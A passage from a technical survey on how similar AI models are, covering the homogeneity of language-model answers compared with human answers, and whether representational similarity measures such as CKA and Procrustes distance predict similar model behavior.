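A researcher can also group answers by meaning and count the groups. Jiang and colleagues plotted embeddings of the time metaphors in two dimensions and saw a large region for "time is a river" and a smaller one for "time is a weaver". But such a plot leaves out most of the differences between embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two dimensions captured only 18 percent of the variance in 2,150 of the original project's answers, from 43 models.

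They then had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what the answer compared time to. They did the same for 750 new answers from 15 models, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Time compared to | 43 original models (%) | 15 mostly newer models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| river | 90.2 | 80.5 |
| thief | 4.5 | 16.4 |
| weaver or tapestry | 3.3 | 13.6 |
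| sculptor | 1.3 | 18.4 |

The percentages for the newer models add up to more than 100 because 132 of the answers listed several metaphors. Of the 617 answers with just one metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river, and no other metaphor exceeded 5.2 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues present this as evidence against the two-cluster description, and they are right that only a small minority of answers use the weaver metaphor. But answers that mostly share one metaphor are, if anything, more homogeneous than answers split between two. Their stronger objection is that answers about time are unusually uniform. When they labeled the main idea of each answer on 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 68 percent of answers about time but 23 percent of those about nature.

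The number of groups depends on the method and on how finely it divides the answers. Three clustering algorithms found 42, 5 and 4 groups in the original time metaphors. Even within the river metaphor, the labels for the newer models distinguish 49 points about time. Treating all river metaphors as one group hides those differences, but a finer division could make almost every answer look unique.

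The same change can also affect embeddings and idea counts differently. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, the effective number of dimensions in the pooled embeddings rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't statistically significant. So much of the extra variety may have been in wording, although the labeler also left more answers unclassified under the poet prompt.

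### Choosing a baseline

Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated prompts have similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same prompt easily exceed this chance level, because any two sensible answers about phone cases are more alike than an answer about phone cases and one about the meaning of life. They describe this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

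A stricter comparison uses pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 for these pairs when Claude Fable 5 identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2 percent above 0.8 with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore conclude that some convergence remains, but much less than the chance level suggests. The comparison is rough because the 61.2 percent describes single models repeating themselves and appears to count averages for each prompt, while the pairs with different ideas mix answers from 43 models.

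Some of the prompts allow little variety. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) rates the openness of "Create a short summary about the Nissan R390" as low, since accurate summaries of one car will resemble each other. When Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers each prompt allowed, 19 percent of the responses were "fewer than 3". But average similarity was 0.80 for the more open prompts and 0.84 for the others, so narrow prompts don't explain most of the overlap. The exact wording doesn't matter much either. In a separate test with 30 prompts, similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same prompt and 0.78 between answers to the prompt and answers to its paraphrases.

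A model's repeated answers provide another baseline. If two models gave the same answers with the same probabilities, an answer from one would be as similar to the other model's answers as to its own model's. The difference can be measured as

gap = (similarity within A + similarity within B) / 2 − similarity between A and B

For a single prompt, this is half the squared distance between the two models' average embeddings. The table applies the formula to averages Jiang and colleagues report for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose similarity to itself is 0.88.

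| GPT-4o compared with | Similarity between models | Similarity within the other model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

GPT-4o's answers are less similar to the small Llama model's than to Claude's, but the gap between within-model and cross-model similarity is larger for Claude. The Llama model's answers vary a lot among themselves, which lowers their similarity to any other model's answers. GPT-4o's answers are about as similar to DeepSeek-V3's as to those of OpenAI's own smaller model.

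Newer models repeat themselves about as much as older ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average within-model similarity of 0.805 in their 15 models, which is in line with the earlier results, although they used only requests for metaphors. The score ranged from 0.74 for metaphors about food to 0.85 for those about time.

### People's answers to the same prompts

None of these baselines shows whether models are more alike than people. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared the two by giving three standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven language models from different developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. They joined each respondent's answers to a question into one text, embedded it, and measured the distance between respondents as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so larger distances mean more variety.

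| Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were more alike than the people's on every test, even though individual answers from the two groups scored about the same for originality. The differences are large, but the study's extremely small p-values overstate its precision because it included only seven models.

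Similar format or length could have made the models' answers look more alike than their ideas were. Wenger and Kenett therefore reworded the object-use prompt until the models' answers were about as long as people's. They also repeated the comparison using only one-word answers, which gave distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. This halved the difference from 0.28 to 0.14. Phrasing may account for some of the reduction, but one-word answers also make shared ideas harder to detect.

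The models' answers had far more words in common than people's did. Using a system prompt to tell the models to give bold, original answers, with a promise of $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between models on the object-use test from 0.459 to 0.576, which was still well below the human figure.

Some of the online participants may have used a chatbot, which would make people look more alike than they are. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspected bots and compared the rest with data from in-person studies that predate widespread chatbot use. The earlier participants' answers were more varied on the object-use test and less varied on the other two.

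*Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares how evenly people and models spread their word use across a vocabulary. This measure depends less on the amount of text than a count of different words does. People scored highest on sentence completion, but one configuration of Gemini 2.5 scored higher than they did on word association.

Jiang and colleagues collected people's ratings of the models' answers but no human answers to their 100 prompts. People may also usually compare time to a river, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

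## Whether similar representations mean similar behavior

Researchers often compute an internal measure such as CKA to learn whether two models will behave alike. They can check the measure by comparing the models' behavior directly. If two representations differ greatly by this measure, the models should also differ in what they can do.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) say that a measure's score should change when a change to the representation affects performance (sensitivity) and stay nearly the same when it doesn't (specificity). They tested CKA, variants of CCA and Procrustes distance, mainly on BERT, a 2018 language model.

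### Changes that matter and changes that don't

To test specificity, Ding and colleagues compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. They expected small distances, because such models make similar predictions. Under PWCCA, however, a model's seventh layer was farther from the other model's seventh layer than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better: a model's seventh layer was closer to the other model's seventh layer than to its own fourth or tenth. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only if they were four or five layers apart.

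Researchers tested the sensitivity of similarity measures by deleting principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. After each deletion, they trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected if the measured distance between the original and reduced representations was greater than the distance between the representations of two models with different random seeds. The probe's accuracy was 80 percent before any deletion, and guessing would give 50 percent.

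| Measure | Components deleted before detection (%) | Probe accuracy by then (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55 | 75 |
| Procrustes distance | about 85 | 70 |
| Linear CKA | 97 | 63 |

On this layer, a 17-point loss of accuracy could therefore come with a CKA difference no larger than the usual difference between seeds. This can happen because CKA weights components by their variance. In the earlier example of a layer with one component of variance 10 and ten of variance 1, deleting the ten small components lowers CKA only to √(100/110), or 0.95, but it lowers normalized Bures similarity to √(10/20), or 0.71, and the mean canonical correlation to 1/11, or 0.09.

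These tests assume that seeds don't matter and that deleted components do. Ding and colleagues replaced that assumption with a measurement:

1. Collect representations that differ in some way, such as seed or layer.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
3. For each of the others, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

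| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | questions and answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and components deleted | film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, a set of trick sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
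| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed of an image network | corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

Ding and colleagues favor Procrustes distance because it is never far behind the best measure. But its average correlation across the language tests was 0.58, only slightly higher than CKA's 0.56 and PWCCA's 0.54.

The HANS result is the most surprising. The 100 models were equally good at judging whether one ordinary sentence follows from another, but their accuracy on the trick sentences in HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Distances computed only on ordinary sentences still partly predicted these differences in accuracy. So some of the variation between seeds that had looked like noise in the specificity test reflected real differences in behavior.

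But those 100 models all came from one pretrained parent. When the pretraining seed also varied, none of the measures predicted much, and the same was true of image networks trained from scratch. These cases are the closest to independent training. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these cases for a correlation to appear. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of behavior, since two models with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same ones.

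### Six tests and no overall winner

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, of 24 measures across 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of their six tests use behavior as the standard. For these, they trained ten networks that differ only in seed and checked whether pairs with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy, or more similar probabilities for each answer.

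Three other tests use groups of networks that should differ because they were trained differently. In the first, the researchers vary how random the training labels are. In the second, they add shortcuts, which are artificial marks that reveal the label with varying reliability. In the third, they vary how much they alter the training examples to make the networks robust. Two networks from the same group should be more alike than two from different groups. The last test checks whether layers of a single network become less similar the farther apart they are.

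The table gives results for BERT on film reviews, followed by an 18-layer residual network on photographs. Neighbor overlap here means intersection over union.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Neighbor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06, 0.36 | −0.14, 0.21 | −0.33, −0.02 | 0.17, −0.11 |
| Difference in probabilities | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.24 | −0.32, 0.13 | 0.54, 0.36 |
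| Random labels | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.81 | 0.35, 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.32, 0.99 | 0.64, 1.00 |
| Altered training examples | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.71 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.39, 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.11 | 0.96, 0.55 |

The scores in the first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. The scores in the middle rows are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means that a measure separates the groups perfectly. An uninformative measure would score 0.44 on average with two groups of five networks and 0.17 with five such groups, because those are the fractions of pairs that come from the same group.

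No measure did best in every domain. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbor overlap did best on images, and Procrustes distance was always in the top half. Preprocessing also affected the scores. On BERT with random labels, Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when the researcher first scaled each activation matrix to the same norm, and 0.86 without that scaling.

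The row on probabilities is the most directly relevant to behavior. In these examples, the highest correlation for any of the 24 measures was 0.56 for BERT and 0.45 for the image network. A researcher can therefore use a measure to guess which of two pairs of networks differs more in its outputs, but will often be wrong. The correlations are also imprecise, because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks.

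Klabunde and colleagues compared only the last hidden layer. Differences in output may also come from the classifier applied to that layer, and no measure of the layer alone can detect those. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, try to capture more of each network by combining several layers. They convert each layer's centered Gram matrix into a table of probabilities for a random walk among the inputs, with steps more likely between inputs that the layer represents as similar. They then multiply the tables of several layers to get one table for the network, and compare the tables of two networks in the same way as CKA. They report the best results so far on both of ReSi's behavioral tests for language and images.

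### Predicting which models will work together

In *To Align or Not To Align* (October 2026), Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić tested whether similarity predicts how well two models can be combined. They measured the similarity between an image model and a language model in each of 72 pairs, using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They then trained a small adapter to connect each pair and recorded how often the connected models picked the right caption for a photograph.

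Neighbor overlap measured before this training correlated with the success rate at 0.84 on one set of photographs and 0.83 on another. For CKA, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.68. Local agreement predicted success better here, which fits the task, since picking a caption means finding the nearest match.

However, much of the prediction doesn't depend on which two models are paired. An image model's average overlap with a whole collection of language models predicted success just as well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. That average was 0.140 for CLIP models, which learned from captions, and 0.058 for models that learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The type of image model alone could therefore predict a good deal, but overlap also predicted success within each type, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Multiplying a pair's own overlap by the image model's average raised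 the correlations to 0.90 and 0.91.

Gröger and colleagues also merged image models by averaging their weights. They fine-tuned each of 14 models separately on eight tasks, merged the versions of each model two at a time, and measured how much accuracy each merged model kept. Over 392 merges, the accuracy kept had a correlation of 0.67 with neighbor overlap but only 0.25 with CKA. Both models in each merge were fine-tuned from the same model, so they weren't independently trained.

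Merging worked better for types of model that had less overlap with other types, as measured by the general score, so a high similarity score is not a general sign that models will combine well. These results also do not show that the models in a pair already give the same answers, because the adapter and the merging both change the models' behavior.

### The same outputs from different representations

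Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have a CKA close to 0. Rescaling single neurons in a ReLU network, in a way that preserves its outputs, can produce such a pair. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations on four inputs are (0, 0, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 0, 2). A researcher multiplies the first neuron's activations by 10 in one copy of the network and the second neuron's by 10 in another copy, then divides the scaled neuron's outgoing weights by 10 in each copy.

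Nearly all the variance lies along the first neuron in the first copy and along the second neuron in the second copy. The two neurons are uncorrelated, so CKA between the copies is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. Each input's nearest neighbor also differs between the copies, so neighbor overlap with k = 1 is 0. Identical behavior therefore guarantees neither a high CKA nor shared neighbors.

Canonical correlation analysis still gives these copies a score of 1, because a linear map turns one representation into the other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, describe when identical outputs guarantee such a map. They consider models that calculate the probability of output y for input x as

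p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the model's last representation of the input x, g(y) is a vector the model learned for output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Most language models and classifiers have this form. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then f in one model is an invertible linear transformation of f in the other.

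The theorem requires that the representations and the output vectors each vary in every direction of the space. This is possible only if there are more outputs than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 outputs, one for each token, and far fewer dimensions. But a classifier with ten classes and a last layer of 512 neurons has too few outputs. They depend on at most nine directions of the space, so the representations can differ freely in the others.

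Real models never give exactly the same probabilities, and almost the same isn't enough. The usual way to compare two sets of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of ln(p/q), where p and q are the first and second models' probabilities for an output, and each output is weighted by p. Suppose one model gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and another gives them 0.998, 0.0001 and 0.0019. Their probabilities for each wrong answer differ by a factor of 19, but the KL divergence is only 0.005 because it gives unlikely outputs almost no weight.

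Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models with almost the same outputs and unrelated representations. Each model places the inputs of a class in a cluster near that class's output vector, but the order of the clusters around the origin differs between the two models. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident without moving the clusters. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their representations never exceeded 0.001.

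In one experiment, image networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in the last representation, so that it could be plotted. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, and the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. But their outputs weren't close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The experiment shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but it doesn't show that this happens in practice when networks have nearly identical outputs.

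The researchers then define a stricter distance between outputs, which uses the logarithms of the probabilities and so counts disagreements about unlikely outputs. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations.

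### Networks matched in accuracy

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, used ordinary training to teach pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair began with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same sequence of images of all ten digits. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97 percent accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

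Sixteen of the 20 pairs reached this standard. Their CKA, averaged over two layers, was about 0.86, and they gave different answers for 3.06 percent of the images, which is a lot of disagreement for networks this accurate. At the end of the main experiment, the 20 pairs had average error rates of 1.40 and 1.52 percent, so they could differ on at most 2.92 percent of the images. They differed on 2.74 percent. If Mutlu measured error and disagreement on the same images, the networks had very few mistakes in common.

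CKA didn't rise in five pairs that trained together for five times as long. Yet the two representations in each pair held almost the same information about the digits. New linear classifiers trained on them with 500 examples of each digit differed in accuracy by 0.09 points on average within a pair. With 50 examples of each, they differed by 0.58 points, so one representation was slightly easier to learn from.

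In a further test, Mutlu replaced the ReLU function with a version that keeps a small fraction of each negative number. Average CKA rose from 0.85 to 0.89, and the share of images on which the paired networks disagreed fell from 2.56 to 1.44 percent. This suggests that representations and answers can become more alike together, but the test included only five pairs, and the rise in CKA wasn't statistically significant. The networks in each pair also shared their starting weights, which made them less independent than networks with different seeds.

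### When the task leaves little choice

Under stronger assumptions, similar behavior implies similar representations. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, start from the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, then every neuron that matters for the task in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network. If the networks use ReLU, the two neurons' inputs to the ReLU are the same up to a constant factor.

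The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU function. A neuron's output stops changing when its input falls below zero, which leaves a bend in what the next layer receives. A linear map can't remove or move that bend. If the two networks match both before and after the function, their bends must be in the same places, so individual neurons in one network correspond to individual neurons in the other. A second theorem shows that if two networks have no spare neurons and solve a hard enough task, a linear match at the final layer implies a match at every earlier one.

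The guarantee depends on how many neurons the task requires. If a layer has d neurons and every network of that design needs at least m of them to solve the task, at least m/d of the neurons have a counterpart. For a layer of 1,000 neurons and a task that requires 50, the guaranteed share is 5 percent. Large trained networks usually have many more neurons than they need, so the theorem may guarantee counterparts for only a small share of their neurons. The theorem is compatible with the finding that only a few percent of GPT-2's neurons recur across seeds, and that these neurons also don't match exactly up to a linear map.

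The tests on BERT and on image networks show that the choice of measure matters a great deal for the networks researchers actually compare. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice matters little for hard tasks, but they studied minimal networks, where this does hold.

### What a shared representation guarantees

A CKA of exactly 1 means the two representations differ only by a rotation or reflection, a shift and a change of scale. Any linear classifier for one representation can then be converted into a classifier for the other that makes the same predictions on the evaluation inputs. The models may still make different predictions if their later layers differ.

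A score just below 1 guarantees much less than a score of exactly 1. For example, two models might each have a layer with one component of variance 100 that doesn't affect the answer and another of variance 1 that determines it. If the models share the large component but have unrelated small ones, CKA is about 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even though their answers are unrelated. BERT's loss of accuracy after the deletions is a milder case of the same problem.

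Almudévar and Ortega use information instead of distances to describe what carries over from representations to behavior. They count two representations as functionally similar for a task if neither holds information about the answer that the other lacks. Representations that are similar for a fine-grained task are also similar for coarser versions of it. For example, if two representations hold the same information about a dog's breed, they also hold the same information about whether it is a terrier, because the breed determines that. The reverse doesn't follow. Equal information about the whole input is the limiting case, because reconstructing the input is the finest possible task.

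As with stitching, this condition is too easy to meet if a later layer can use the information in any way at all. The researchers therefore count only usable information, which they define relative to a family of predictors V:

usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing the representation Z, and H(Y | Z) is the lowest it can achieve with Z. Suppose Z consists of two independent random bits and Y is whether they differ. If V includes every possible predictor, one of them can compute Y from Z, so the usable information is 1 bit. If V includes only linear classifiers, none does better than guessing, so the usable information is 0. A second representation that gives Y directly has 1 bit of usable information in both cases. A flexible later layer could therefore predict Y equally well from either representation, while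 a linear layer could predict it only from the second.

The extra loss after stitching measures the information about the answer that a particular receiver can use from its own representation but can't get from the sender's through the permitted maps. If stitching works in both directions on a task with 1,000 kinds of object, a researcher can infer that it would also work for telling animals from vehicles, provided the later layers can combine the 1,000 answers into two. The researcher can't infer whether it would work for a task that requires finer distinctions, such as telling apart two dogs of the same breed.
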